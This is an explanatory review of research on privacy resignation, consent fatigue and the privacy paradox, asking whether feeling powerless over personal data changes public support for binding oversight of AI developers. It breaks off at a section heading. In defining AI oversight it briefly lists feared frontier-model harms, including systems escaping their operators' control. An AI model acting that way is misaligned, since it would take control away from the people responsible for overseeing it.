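# Whether consent fatigue and privacy resignation erode public support for AI oversight

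## What do privacy resignation, consent fatigue and AI oversight mean?

Privacy resignation is wanting control over what others learn about you while believing that you cannot have it. Consent fatigue is weariness from repeated requests for permission, which leads people to click through without reading or choosing. Researchers in communication, marketing and law have studied these attitudes mostly in connection with websites, shops and social media. The attitudes matter for the politics of artificial intelligence because governments are deciding how closely to supervise the companies that build it, and much of the public has been through years of data collection that it disliked and could not stop. It is unclear whether this experience makes people want stronger public supervision of AI or give up on it, and few researchers have tested the question directly.

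A man tells a pollster that he dislikes companies tracking him online. That evening he opens a recipe site, and a banner covering the page asks him to accept cookies, small files that let advertisers recognise a browser from one site to the next. He clicks "accept" within a second. He may be indifferent to tracking and have told the pollster what he thought he was supposed to say. He may think his browsing data is a fair trade for a free recipe. He may be tired after seeing ten banners that day, and willing to press any button that removed this one. Or he may be resigned, meaning that he would refuse if he thought it would keep his data from companies, but he doesn't think it would.

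An observer who sees only the click cannot tell which of these explains it. *The Tradeoff Fallacy* (Turow, Hennessy and Draper, 2015) argues that shoppers who have given up and shoppers who like the bargain may likewise behave identically at the till. The explanation still matters for law. If the man is indifferent or content, a legislator has little reason to act on his behalf. If he is tired, fewer and clearer banners might be enough. If he is resigned, a better banner does not address his complaint. Turow and colleagues accuse marketers of giving policymakers the fair-trade explanation to justify collecting data in ways the public objects to.

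### Names for the gap between worry and behaviour

The privacy paradox is the gap between how much people say they care about privacy and how little they do to protect it. Scholars disagree about who named it. *Privacy Cynicism* (Hoffmann, Lutz and Ranzini, 2016) credits Susan Barnes, who wrote in 2006 about worried adults and teenagers who posted freely on social networks. *Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (Kokolakis, 2015) points to Brown in 2001 and to Norberg and colleagues in 2007, who compared what people intended to disclose with what they then disclosed. The term leaves the cause of the gap open, and some doubt that the gap exists. The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2021 that the paradox is an artefact of measuring worries in one context and behaviour in another, according to the review *Online Privacy Fatigue* (2023). Hoffmann and colleagues report that the evidence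 for the paradox is strongest when the threat comes from companies or states. People do adjust what they share to guard against stalkers and bullies.

Turow and colleagues proposed resignation as the explanation. They defined it as believing that an undesirable outcome is inevitable and feeling powerless to stop it. In their survey, they counted American internet users as resigned if they agreed both that they want control over what marketers can learn about them online and that they have come to accept that they have little. Fifty-eight percent agreed with both statements. In *The corporate cultivation of digital resignation*, Draper and Turow (2019) named this condition "digital resignation". They called it a rational response to consumer surveillance and argued that routine corporate practices encourage it. They offered this claim as a theoretical framework for others to study.

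Unlike an apathetic person, a resigned person cares who has their data but sees no use in acting on it. The literature blurs this distinction because Hargittai and Marwick (2016), in *What Can I Really Do?*, used the label "online apathy" for people who plainly did care. Their 40 American students and recent graduates, in ten focus groups, used pseudonyms, deleted cookies and asked friends not to tag them in photographs, but still expected to lose control of their information. They also use the term "resigned pragmatism", which fits better. Individual cases can still be hard to classify. One 21-year-old woman said that privacy mattered to her, but not enough to give up the internet for it. She was resigned if she saw no tolerable alternative, but making a trade if she had considered one and rejected it.

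Hoffmann and colleagues define privacy cynicism as an attitude of uncertainty, powerlessness and mistrust towards the way online services handle personal data, which makes protecting oneself seem futile. *Data capitalism and the user* (Lutz, Hoffmann and Ranzini, 2020) later added resignation as a fourth component. On this account, cynicism lets people use services they mistrust without the discomfort of acting against their own beliefs, because they are convinced that protection is useless. In German focus groups that Hoffmann and colleagues held in 2014, one participant called himself careless with his data and said that the alternative was to become a dropout in the mountains. A person can also be resigned without being cynical. For example, she may think that the supermarket means well and still see no way to keep her purchases out of its database.

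Fatigue is the most loosely used of these terms. Choi, Park and Jung (2018), in *The role of privacy fatigue in online privacy behavior*, drew on burnout research and gave privacy fatigue two dimensions, emotional exhaustion and cynicism. In their survey of 324 internet users, fatigue was more strongly correlated with privacy behaviour than concern about privacy was, though the survey was about data, not AI. Other researchers use the term more broadly. Of the 23 studies in *Online Privacy Fatigue*, 17 tie fatigue to a loss of control and the other six to a feeling that protection is futile, so much of the fatigue they describe is close to resignation. Consent fatigue is narrower because it comes from the requests themselves, and a person could have it while believing that every refusal works.

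### Notice and consent

The requests come from a legal model called notice and consent, in which a company discloses its data practices and the individual agrees or declines. American lawyers also call it notice and choice, and JD Supra's *Is It Time to Rethink Notice and Choice* traces it to the fair information practices of the 1970s. The notice is usually a privacy policy, and people make the choice by clicking "I agree" or continuing to use the site. According to *Beyond Notice and Choice*, the case for the model rests on two claims. The first is that visitors could give free and informed consent if companies carried out notice and choice properly. The second is that everyone's separate decisions add up to an acceptable balance between privacy and the benefits of using data.

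Informed consent is hard to achieve when people meet so many privacy policies. Turow and colleagues cite an estimate by Lorrie Cranor and Aleecia McDonald that reading every policy one meets would take 25 days a year. The term "privacy policy" also misleads people. Of Turow's respondents, 65 percent did not know that a site with a privacy policy may still share their data without permission. In *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2013), Solove objected that people make privacy decisions one transaction at a time, while the harms to privacy accumulate across all of them. He saw no easy solution, because paternalistic rules that forbid a practice outright deny people the choice.

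The consent model reliably moves work from the company and the regulator to the individual. As Solove summarises it, lawmakers give people rights and leave them to weigh costs and benefits, and their consent then legitimises nearly any use of the data. Corren, writing in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, calls this work the consent burden and wants regulators to account for it as they already do for the burden of regulation on firms. Blame shifts to the individual too. Nora Draper, one of the originators of the resignation concept, said in Policy & Internet's *We aren't "rational actors" when it comes to privacy* that talk of "control" leads people to treat an unwanted exposure as somebody's failure to manage the settings.

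### AI oversight

AI oversight means binding public supervision of AI developers and systems through safety rules, compulsory testing, licences, a dedicated agency, or legal liability for harm. It does not include companies' voluntary promises. The systems most at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The harms people fear from them include large cyberattacks, help with building weapons, and systems that escape their operators' control.

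Data protection law governs what organisations may do with information about identifiable people, and gives those people rights, such as seeing the information, correcting it or refusing some uses of it. AI oversight governs what developers build and release, regardless of whose data they used. The European Union has a separate statute for each, the General Data Protection Regulation of 2016 and the AI Act of 2024. The two fields overlap when, for example, companies train models on personal data or use software to rank job applicants.

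Someone visiting a recipe site can refuse a cookie, even if he doubts that refusing helps, but he cannot opt out of a frontier model's risks. If criminals use a model to break into a hospital's computers, patients who have never used a chatbot suffer along with everyone else. People have very few ways to protect themselves from such risks, so there is little self-protection for them to dismiss as futile. Nearly all the influence an ordinary person could have over these risks is through politics or joining with others to pressure companies.

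Low felt control and low political efficacy are therefore two different kinds of powerlessness. Felt control is how much say a person believes they have over the use of their data, or of AI, in their own life. Political efficacy is the belief that one can take part in politics competently (internal efficacy) and that government responds to people like oneself (external efficacy). Resigned people have low felt control over their data by definition, but their political efficacy may be high or low.

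### What "support" consists of, and two rival answers

"Support for AI oversight" covers four things, and any of them could change while the others stayed put:

- Direction of support is whether a person wants more regulation, less, or the same amount. An ordinary poll question records this.
- Intensity of support is how much the issue weighs with a person against everything else they care about, when they vote or spend money for instance.
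- Confidence that rules would work is whether a person expects officials to enforce the rules and companies to obey them.
- Action is what a person does about it, such as voting on the issue, filing a complaint, writing to a representative or joining a group.

Hargittai and Marwick's focus groups on data privacy show that some people want a rule but expect nothing from it. Participants disagreed about who was responsible for privacy, and most often said that technology companies had to keep information secure once a person had shared it. A smaller number looked to government, including a 21-year-old woman who thought there needed to be "some kind of oversight" of what companies capture and share. Others found this too idealistic, and several groups dismissed as impractical the European "right to be forgotten", which lets people ask search engines to remove links about them. With only forty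 participants from on and around one campus, the study cannot establish how common this combination of views is.

One view is that resignation erodes support. People who have found that nothing they do changes what companies collect begin to treat collection as a fact of life, and they expect the next law to fail too. Dencik and Cable's *The Advent of Surveillance Realism* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion from ten focus groups and eleven interviews with activists in Britain in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden leaked documents on mass surveillance by American and British intelligence agencies. Participants were uneasy about data collection but treated it as normal, which the paper attributes to resignation rather than consent. It argues that this combination limits people's ability to imagine alternatives. Draper said in the *Policy & Internet* interview that feeling powerless may discourage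 individual and collective action. Both sources concern data and surveillance rather than AI, and both base their causal argument on conversations, without comparing the political views of resigned people with those of others.

The opposite view is that resignation increases support for oversight. Resigned people, unlike indifferent ones, still want control, and because they have concluded that they cannot get it by themselves, they have a reason to want an authority that can. If resignation is a rational response, as Draper and Turow hold, it may be a sound judgement about how little one's own clicks achieve, and imply nothing about legislation. Hargittai and Marwick similarly suggest that a comprehensive data protection law would ease the minds of worried people, but they did not test that either. The literature has also not examined AI in any systematic way. *Special theme in Big Data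 & Society on Digital Resignation*, from the Nordic Centre for Internet and Society, lists ten articles on subjects from encrypted messaging to the welfare state, and none of them is about AI oversight.

These views conflict only when they concern the same part of support. The man on the recipe site could tell the pollster that he wants strict rules for AI, expect companies to get round them, and never let the matter affect his vote. His support depends largely on how far his sense of futility extends. If he feels that only his own clicks are futile, a regulator is the obvious remaining hope, but he loses that hope if he feels the same about government. Turow and colleagues wrote that people they met had decided they could not change government policy any more than business policy. However, that was an impression from conversations, and neither of the two statements they used to count resigned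 people mentions government.

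## How is privacy resignation measured, and how common is it?

About three quarters of American adults who use the internet say that they want control over what marketers learn about them and that they have little of it, according to Turow, Lelkes and colleagues in *Americans Can't Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data*. The research organisation NORC surveyed 2,014 people for the study between 8 August and 8 September 2022, 1,919 of them online and 95 by telephone. Respondents could strongly agree, agree, disagree or strongly disagree with each of twelve statements about their data. The researchers measured resignation with two of these statements, which they mixed randomly among the others so that respondents would not connect them.

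Ninety-one percent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn about them online, and 79 percent agreed that they had come to believe they had little such control. The 74 percent who agreed with both statements counted as resigned. Because nearly everyone wants control, this figure is only five points lower than the share who feel they lack it. The overlap would have been about 72 percent even if the two answers had been unrelated. The 74 percent is therefore mostly a count of people who feel powerless over marketers' data collection, and it has no direct bearing on how people feel about AI.

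NORC invited 7,141 members of its standing panel, and 28 percent of them completed the survey. Counting people who had earlier declined to join the panel, the response rate was 4.5 percent, which Turow and colleagues call good for a national survey. NORC weighted the answers to match the population, and the margin of error is about three points. Weighting cannot correct for people who stay off survey panels because they dislike handing over information, and we don't know whether they are more or less resigned than average. Facebook paid for the survey with an unrestricted grant.

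### Has resignation grown since 2015?

Turow and colleagues' figure rose from 58 percent in 2015 to 74 percent in 2022, but some of that rise may come from changes in how they asked. In 2015 interviewers telephoned all 1,506 respondents, whereas in 2022 nearly everyone answered on a screen. The wording also changed, from having "come to accept" that they had little control to having "come to believe" it. The 2022 report quotes both versions in different places, but the journal article, *Americans Cannot Consent to Companies' Use of Their Data* (Turow, Lelkes and colleagues, 2023), uses only "believe". Someone who is furious about tracking and blocks it wherever she can could believe that she has little control without accepting it.

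The increase was also entirely in mild agreement. The share who strongly agreed that they had little control fell from 31 to 26 percent, while the share who simply agreed rose from 34 to 53 percent. Mild resignation may have spread, but the survey's move from telephone to web could also produce this pattern, because people use the ends of a scale differently when they hear the options than when they read them.

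The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked the public the same question about control in 2019 and 2023. McClain, Faverio and colleagues (2023) report in *How Americans View Data Privacy* that 73 percent of 5,101 adults felt they had very little or no control over the data companies collect about them, and 79 percent felt this about the government. Both shares were lower than in 2019. Pew did not combine the question with one about wanting control, so its figures measure how much control people feel they have, not resignation. They are still a better guide to the recent trend than the two Annenberg surveys, and they suggest that the feeling of powerlessness was already very common by 2019 and had not grown by 2023.

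### Who is resigned

Resignation is more common among Americans who are older, richer, better educated or white. The 2022 survey gives these shares:

| Group | Share resigned |
|---|---|
| More than a bachelor's degree | 84% |
| High school or less | 70% |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 82% |
| Income of $30,000 or less | 65% |
| Older than 75 | 80% |
| Aged 18 to 35 | 69% |
| White | 78% |
| Asian | 68% |
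| Black | 62% |

Resignation did not differ between men and women. Turow and colleagues report these shares one characteristic at a time, so it is unclear whether income, for example, would still matter among people with the same schooling. Asian respondents made up only 6 percent of the sample, or roughly 120 people, so their figure is imprecise. The 2015 survey also found more resignation among white and better-educated people, but no difference by age.

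Turnout in American elections rises with age, education and income, and the groups that vote most are also the most resigned. The electorate is therefore probably somewhat more resigned than the adult population as a whole, and a candidate who wins over likely voters is mostly winning over people who feel they have lost control of their data. The pattern also counts against the simplest version of the claim that resignation makes people withdraw from politics. But resigned people may still vote less than neighbours with the same income and schooling, and group percentages cannot show whether they do.

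Perhaps better-off people feel less in control because people have to know something about tracking before they can give up on stopping it. In 2015 Turow and colleagues found that the respondents who knew most about marketers' practices were more likely to be resigned. The 2022 survey gives this explanation much less support. Respondents took a quiz of 17 true-or-false questions about online data practices, and 77 percent failed. About 74 percent of those who failed were resigned, compared with about 77 percent of those who passed.

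Pew's figures suggest a different explanation. Sixty-one percent of adults were sceptical that anything they did to manage their privacy online would make much difference, including 50 percent of people with a high school education or less and 70 percent of college graduates. The less educated were also more likely to say that privacy was not that big a deal to them (33 percent against 24) and that whoever held their information would do what is right (23 against 16). So part of the gap may be that people with less schooling worry less and trust more. Feeling overwhelmed by managing privacy, which is nearer to fatigue than to resignation, hardly varied with education, ranging from 35 to 39 percent across the groups.

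*Inequalities in Privacy Cynicism* (2024) attributes cynicism to interpersonal, cultural, technological, economic and political constraints on what users can do. This suggests that people with the least money and the fewest alternatives would be the most cynical, but the American surveys find nearly the reverse. Both could be right if the most constrained people are also less likely to notice what companies collect, or have more pressing worries.

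### Feeling powerless and giving up

A single yes-or-no count can hide the difference between feeling powerless and having given up. To separate such feelings, Lutz and colleagues measured four dimensions of privacy cynicism in a 2017 survey of 1,008 people in Germany. Powerlessness was the most prevalent and resignation the least. Respondents felt quite powerless and distrustful, but most had not concluded that protecting their data was pointless.

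"Resignation" has a narrower meaning on the German scale than in the American surveys. An American who meets the two-statement test would score high on the German scale's measure of powerlessness, but high on resignation only if she also thought protective steps were useless. This difference in definition could explain most of why Americans appear more resigned than Germans.

The 2022 American survey includes a statement close to the German sense of resignation, since Turow and colleagues adapted their twelve statements partly from the German study. Forty-six percent agreed that trying to protect their personal data online makes no difference, and 53 percent disagreed. Yet 80 percent agreed that it would be naive to think they could *reliably* protect their data, including 73 percent of the people who thought that trying did make a difference. People can think that effort helps without expecting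 it to work every time. If resignation means thinking that effort is useless, then fewer than half of Americans are resigned, and the 74 percent figure includes many people who think that trying helps.

The German results also complicate the link with education. Lutz and colleagues found that people with better internet skills were less cynical, although no less mistrustful. These results needn't conflict with the link, because internet skills differ from formal education and the two surveys measure different feelings. People who had experienced a privacy threat were more cynical. All of these findings are correlations from one round of questions.

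In *Examining Canadian Smart Home Technology Users' Perceptions of Privacy, Risks, Safety*, Di Nallo, Chu and colleagues (2026) applied the four German dimensions to a 2023 survey of 881 Canadian owners of devices such as voice-controlled speakers. Powerlessness was again the most common, at 37 percent, and resignation the least common, at 26 percent. This is weak support for the German ordering, because the researchers matched the dimensions to answers from a more general questionnaire. They counted people as resigned if they worried about being monitored and were unsure whether they could protect their information, which is much weaker than believing protection is futile. They recruited through their own professional channels and social media, and 93 percent of respondents were under 40.

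Other answers in the Canadian survey make it even harder to interpret. Sixty-eight percent believed their device collected no personal information, so much of the sample had no reason to feel resigned. Ninety-six percent of the smart-speaker owners said they had read the terms and conditions. The researchers found this surprising and suggested that the sample's high level of education might explain it, but it seems at least as likely that respondents answered carelessly or wanted to look good.

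### What agreement can and cannot show

Some respondents to agree-or-disagree questions will agree with almost anything that sounds reasonable. The Annenberg rule counts people as resigned only if they agree with its statements, so this tendency raises the figure. The 2022 answers show signs of this. Eighteen percent agreed that they did not care what companies learned about them online, but 91 percent agreed that they wanted control over what marketers could learn, so at least 9 percent must have agreed with both. Sixty-nine percent trusted themselves to make the right decisions about their data, while 80 percent were not sure that they were taking the right steps to protect it, so at least 49 percent must have agreed with both. Turow and colleagues suggest that people meant they trusted themselves more than they trusted marketers, which is plausible, but the statement was not worded that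 way.

Habitual agreement cannot account for most of the 74 percent, though. Only 14 percent agreed that companies could be trusted to use their data with their best interests in mind, so the great majority were willing to disagree with a statement. Pew also asked people how much control they had, rather than whether they agreed with a statement, and 73 percent reported little or no control over companies' data collection, not far below Annenberg's 79 percent.

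It is harder to work around the measure's lack of degree. Someone who mildly agrees with both statements and rarely thinks about the subject counts the same as someone who strongly agrees with both and resents it daily. Only 26 percent strongly agreed that they had little control, so at most about a quarter of respondents could be strongly resigned. Another way to narrow the group is to count only resigned people who also thought that what companies know about them could hurt them, which was 62 percent of respondents. Depending on the definition, the same survey can put the resigned share of the public anywhere from a quarter to three quarters, and the larger the share, the less it shows about how much the issue matters to the people in it.

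### Following the same people for ten years

The surveys described so far questioned each respondent only once, so they cannot show how a person becomes resigned. Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Neglect to Resignation*, interviewed 31 smartphone users in China in 2014 and went back to them in 2017, 2020 and 2023. Twenty-five people completed all four rounds, and 20 of those moved through the same three stages. At first they accepted that apps needed their contacts, photos and location to work. Then advertisements and recommendations began to reflect what they had done in other apps, and they took limited precautions such as switching off permissions. By the end they judged the precautions largely useless and mostly stopped taking them. One participant, who in 2014 had thought it reasonable for a phone to access photos and audio, said in 2023, "I basically do nothing, because it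 cannot be solved at all."

Of the other five, three still protected themselves in 2023, one had never taken much interest, and one had thought the problem unsolvable from the start. That last person had more education and technical knowledge than most of the group, which fits the American pattern, though this is only one case.

Meng and colleagues attribute the last stage to AI systems that infer personal facts from ordinary traces such as searches, voices and locations, which made refusing any single permission seem pointless. They treat AI as a cause of privacy resignation, but their interviews were about privacy on phones, not about whether anyone should supervise the companies that build AI. The causal account rests on participants' own explanations, without a comparison group. The researchers recruited participants through social networks and referrals, so the figure of 20 out of 25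 is not an estimate for China. The study's advantage is that it recorded people's views as they held them at the time. Most of these users had tried to protect themselves before they gave up, but someone who interviewed them only in 2023 might have thought they had never cared.

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in 2021, between the third and fourth rounds of interviews, but most participants still stopped protecting their privacy. They might have given up sooner without the law, or they may barely have noticed it.

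## Why do people who worry about privacy still hand over their data?

Opponents of stricter privacy rules often point out how cheaply people give their data away. If someone tells a pollster that privacy matters to her but reveals her income to save a euro on a DVD, they argue, the purchase is the better guide to what she wants. On this view, laws based on her answer would give her more privacy than she is willing to pay for, and public demand for regulation would be widespread but weak.

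Solove (2021), in *The Myth of the Privacy Paradox*, calls this the behaviour valuation argument and finds it in the work of several academics. The law professor Omri Ben-Shahar concluded in 2016 that there was "no proven need for protective regulation" of data collection. James Cooper and Joshua Wright, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission, argued that the commission was pushing companies to supply too much privacy. The economist Caleb Fuller thought his findings should add "a dose of humility" to the urge to regulate. Someone could make the same argument about people who tell pollsters they fear AI and then use a chatbot every day, but the experiments behind the argument all concern data privacy.

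### The experiments

Most of these experiments compare what people say about privacy with what they do when protecting it requires a small sacrifice. In the 2007 study by Norberg and colleagues, people gave a market researcher more personal details than they had earlier said they would. In a German experiment that Solove describes, Alastair Beresford, Dorothea Kübler and Sören Preibusch let people buy a DVD from either of two online shops. One charged a euro less but asked for a date of birth and monthly income, while the other asked for a year of birth and favourite colour. Ninety-five percent of the buyers said they were interested in protecting their personal information, and nearly all of them chose the cheaper shop.

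Surveys that ask about prices give similar results. Lior Strahilevitz and Matthew Kugler asked people about Gmail, which then automatically scanned the content of users' email. Respondents rated the scanning 7.63 out of 10 for intrusiveness, but only about 35 percent said they would pay for a service without it. Among those who would, the median amount was $15 a year.

In a larger experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2014, a student club offered every undergraduate $100 in Bitcoin, and 3,108 signed up. Athey, Catalini and Tucker (2017), in *The Digital Privacy Paradox*, used the sign-up to compare students' stated preferences with their choices. The form asked everyone for the email addresses of five friends. It also asked half of the students to name three friends to share a free pizza with. The researchers counted students as protecting their friends' privacy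 if every address they gave was invalid. Among the 1,543 students who saw both requests, 5 percent did this without the pizza and 2.5 percent with it. Students who had said that privacy was important to them responded to the pizza just as the others did.

The pizza changed the behaviour of about one student in forty. It halved the share who gave no genuine address, which Athey and colleagues describe as a large effect from a small incentive, but 95 percent had already given at least one without it. The addresses were also not very private, since the researchers checked them against MIT's online directory. The two requests differed in more than the reward, because students who wanted to share a pizza with their friends had a good reason to name real ones.

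The students' choice of a digital wallet is better evidence, because it affected their own privacy. The page listed four wallets in random order, and they differed in how easily the public, the wallet company or the government could trace payments. About 29 percent of students chose a wallet that hid their payments from a company when one was listed first, but only about 15 percent did when it was listed lower. Because the order was random, the wallet's position must have caused the difference. Students who had said they wanted privacy from such companies were swayed just as easily by the order, and extra information about each wallet's privacy features did little to offset the effect.

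Athey and colleagues offer two interpretations of their results. Small obstacles may push people away from what they really want, in which case they need more protection than notice and consent provides. Or people may say they value privacy in a survey, where saying so requires no sacrifice, but care less about it when protecting it does. The wallet result fits the first interpretation better. The wallet at the top of the page was no cheaper than the ones below it, so students who picked it weren't getting anything in return for their privacy. They were probably not paying much attention, and a choice that depends on the order of a list is poor evidence of how much anyone values privacy.

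In a later version of the same research, *The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture*, Athey, Catalini and colleagues (2026) conclude that notice and consent is unlikely to be an effective safeguard, because more information does not stop people from acting against their stated preferences.

### How closely concern and behaviour go together

People's stated concern about privacy is connected to what they do, but only weakly. In *Online privacy concerns and privacy management*, Baruh, Secinti and Cemalcılar (2017) combined 166 studies from 34 countries, with 75,269 participants. People who worried about privacy were as likely as anyone else to use social networks, but they shared less information and took more steps to protect themselves. The correlation between concern and sharing was −0.13, so differences in concern account for less than 2 percent of the variation in how much people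 share.

Most of these studies compare worried people with less worried people, but the paradox is about whether someone who becomes more worried then shares less. Dienlin, Masur and Trepte (2021), in *A longitudinal analysis of the privacy paradox*, studied this with 1,403 Germans who filled in the same questionnaire three times, six months apart, starting in May 2014. People who worried more than others shared slightly less (a correlation of −0.09), and people also shared slightly less when they were more worried than usual (−0.10). Changes in worry had no detectable effect on sharing six months later, so the study does not establish that worry causes people to share less. It also relied on people's own reports of what they shared.

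Dienlin and colleagues regard their results as further evidence against the paradox. The results do count against the claim that concern and behaviour are unrelated, but an opponent of regulation could accept a correlation of −0.1 and still say that people's worries barely affect what they do. That opponent would find it harder to explain the study's other main result, a correlation of 0.66 between how much people shared and their views on whether it was sensible to share particular details, such as their address or medical information. The correlation is partly this strong because both sets of questions covered the same ten details. Still, people's behaviour was broadly consistent with their views on particular kinds of data, though only loosely related to their general level of worry.

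The American survey by McClain and colleagues suggests why general worry predicts so little. The people most concerned about companies' use of data were far more likely than the least concerned to decline cookies, or to have stopped using an app, website or device for privacy reasons. But concern made little difference to whether people read privacy policies. Forty-five percent of adults were concerned and frequently agreed to policies without reading them. That is a little over half of the 81 percent who were at least somewhat concerned, and unconcerned people did it about as often.

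Knowledge mattered more than concern. Three quarters of the people who knew most about privacy and security frequently skipped privacy policies, compared with 36 percent of those who knew least. The best-informed people also took more protective steps than others, so they probably skipped the policies because they had realized that reading a policy does not change it, rather than out of indifference.

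### What a single choice says about values

Solove argues that surveys measure attitudes to privacy in general, whereas experiments test whether people will accept a specific risk from a specific organisation. A person can value privacy highly and still think a DVD shop is unlikely to do much harm with her date of birth.

He also points out that people who share information don't give up all privacy in it. They may still care whether it is kept secure, what it is used for and who else receives it. Kirsten Martin tested this idea in *Breaking the Privacy Paradox* (2019) and found that people kept strong expectations of privacy after disclosing information. In one of her experiments, people were less willing to deal with a partner who had used an advertising network, even when dealing with that partner would have earned them more money.

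The price people put on privacy also depends heavily on how researchers ask. In a study by Angela Winegar and Cass Sunstein, people would pay about $5 a month to keep their data private but wanted $80 a month to give it up. Some gap is normal, since people usually demand more to part with something than they would pay to get it. But *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) reports an experiment in which the gap was about 5.5 to 1 for privacy, compared with about 3 to 1 for other goods. Which price should guide policy depends on whether people start out owning their privacy or have to buy it, which is one of the things a privacy law decides. An opponent of regulation who cites the $5 figure is therefore assuming that the data belongs to the company by default.

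Solove's argument has two weaknesses. If one purchase is weak evidence of how much a person values privacy in general, then her general attitude is equally weak evidence of what she would accept in a particular case. A large majority for "privacy" would then be weak evidence of support for any specific rule, especially one that made services worse or more expensive. People have also given up data for little in return in many settings, including shops, email and apps, and it is harder to explain all of these choices by the details of each setting.

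### Not knowing the risk

Cofone argues instead that people cannot act sensibly on a risk they cannot estimate. He offered 357 Americans a $7 Starbucks voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink, or a $5 voucher if they did not. They could decide immediately or wait a week and learn more about the website first. Cofone reasoned that people who feared giving in to temptation would pay to commit themselves early, while people unsure of the risk would pay to keep their options open.

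When waiting and deciding immediately were both free, 22 percent of participants waited. When deciding immediately cost a dollar, 61 percent waited. Cofone takes this as evidence that uncertainty drives people's privacy decisions, but many participants may have waited only to keep the dollar. The choices of participants who gave up money are more informative. Seventeen of 118 paid a dollar to wait, and 12 of 120 paid a dollar to commit early to the private voucher. This difference is too small to favour either explanation.

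In the group that faced no charge, a quarter gave up two dollars to keep their name and coffee order off a website, although Cofone had designed the disclosure to be harmless. That is more than one would expect if people cared about privacy only when answering surveys.

### Resignation as the explanation

In a 2022 survey, Turow and colleagues asked respondents to imagine that a supermarket they often visited offered them discounts in exchange for personal information. Forty-seven percent said they would accept. Of those, 81 percent were resigned, while 50 percent believed in trading data for benefits. Turow and colleagues concluded that people who give up their data are far more likely to do so out of resignation than out of belief in the trade.

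The 81 percent figure means less than it seems to, because 74 percent of all respondents were resigned. If 81 percent of the 47 percent who accepted were resigned, they made up 38 percent of the whole sample. The other 36 percent who were resigned must have turned the supermarket down. Out of every 100 respondents, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Accepted the deal | Did not accept | Total |
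|---|---|---|---|
| Resigned | 38 | 36 | 74 |
| Not resigned | 9 | 17 | 26 |
| Total | 47 | 53 | 100 |

About 68 percent of the people who did not accept the deal were resigned (36 out of 53), compared with 81 percent of those who did. Resigned people were more likely to accept than others (51 percent compared with 34 percent), but nearly half of them didn't, so resignation cannot be the whole explanation. Among the people who accepted, 81 percent were resigned and 50 percent believed in the trade, so at least 31 percent were both, and the survey cannot show which motive mattered to them.

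On one measure, belief in a fair trade also does little to explain who accepted the deal. Forty percent of those who accepted thought it was fine for a store to build up a picture of them to improve its service, compared with 39 percent of the whole sample. Resignation distinguishes the two groups better, but only modestly. All of these figures concern what people said they would do in an imaginary supermarket.

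*Privacy Cynicism and its Role in Privacy Decision-Making* (2024) links a similar attitude to people's reported behaviour. In its national survey of 993 Americans, more cynical people reported taking fewer steps to protect their privacy. The study used a theory from health psychology, which holds that people decide whether to protect themselves by weighing how vulnerable they are, whether protection works and how much trouble it is. How strongly each of these judgements was linked to behaviour depended on how cynical people were. Two people who feel equally exposed might therefore behave differently because one of them has lost faith in protecting herself.

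The survey found a correlation, so the causation could run the other way. People who have never bothered to protect their data may adopt the view that protection is pointless because it excuses their inaction. This would fit Hoffmann and colleagues' account of cynicism.

*Taking Stock of Social Media Privacy*, a recent meta-analysis of 79 studies with 51,086 respondents, found that people who felt in control of their privacy or were concerned about it were more likely to protect it. People who trusted the platforms disclosed more. Feeling a lack of control could therefore explain why worried people do so little to protect themselves, although these findings are also correlations.

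### When refusing is easy

Researchers could separate these explanations by making it as easy to refuse tracking as to accept it. Someone who accepts only because refusing is tedious should then refuse. Someone who doesn't care might do either. A resigned person's choice would depend on whether she thought refusing would work.

Apple's tracking prompt comes close to this test. As Turow and colleagues note, Apple requires apps to ask permission before tracking people across other apps and websites. The prompt offers two buttons, "Allow" and "Ask App Not to Track", so either answer takes one tap. Refusing shows that a person would rather not be tracked, which is evidence against the claim that people don't mind. But because refusing takes so little effort, it does not show how much she minds. A person who taps "Allow" may like personalised advertising, or she may doubt that asking an app not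 to track her will stop it.

The experimental evidence suggests that many people don't refuse even when it is easy. *Designing Consent* (Farronato, Fradkin and Lin, 2025) found that people accepted all cookies more than half of the time when the banner did not steer them. Cofone notes that buyers in the DVD experiment showed no preference for the shop that asked for less information when both charged the same price. Inconvenience and cost therefore cannot be the only things that stop people from protecting their data. These people may not care, may not be paying attention, or may not believe that refusing one shop or website makes any difference, and making refusal easy does not show which explanation is right.

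Browser opt-out signals come closer to removing that last doubt, because the user chooses once and the browser passes the refusal to every site. Farronato and colleagues estimate that people would benefit more from choosing once in the browser than from better-designed banners, since they would no longer spend time on repeated decisions. But when people have to find the signal and switch it on themselves, those who do are likely to be unusually concerned and well informed, so their refusals are weak evidence about everyone else. A browser that asked every user once, with both answers equally easy, would be a better test.

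### From behaviour to policy

None of this behaviour is a good guide to whether people support or oppose regulation, because an individual refusal and a law achieve different things. The DVD buyer who pays an extra euro avoids telling one shop her income, whereas a law could change what every company she deals with does. She can sensibly decline to pay the euro and still want the law, just as a person can keep driving to work and support a tax on petrol.

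Notice and consent may also create misleading evidence about what the public wants. The California Consumer Privacy Act, for example, lets people opt out of the sale of their data, but doing so with every company is an endless task. Solove notes that when people don't opt out, opponents of regulation cite this as proof that they don't care. If legislators mistook unused rights for a lack of interest, resignation could weaken oversight without changing anyone's opinion of it.

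Behaviour is more useful as evidence of how strongly people value privacy. Roughly two thirds of Strahilevitz and Kugler's respondents would not pay anything for email without scanning, however intrusive they found the scanning. If a privacy law led email providers to start charging, some people who had supported the law might turn against it. Surveys that ask only whether people want more regulation would miss this, but the experiments give reason to think that support could fall once people saw the costs.

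People's behaviour is even weaker evidence of their policy views on AI oversight than on privacy. Giving up chatbots does not protect anyone from the risks of frontier models, so a person's daily use of a chatbot is very little evidence of whether she wants the government to supervise the company that makes it.

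## Why might feeling powerless raise demand for regulation, or lower it?

A person who feels powerless over her data might want the state to protect it for her, or she might conclude that nobody can. Psychologists, economists and communication scholars have described mechanisms that could lead to either response. Most of their evidence concerns economic policy, religion, elections or laboratory animals. None of it concerns AI oversight, but it does yield testable predictions about that and about privacy rules.

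### Wanting the state to do it instead

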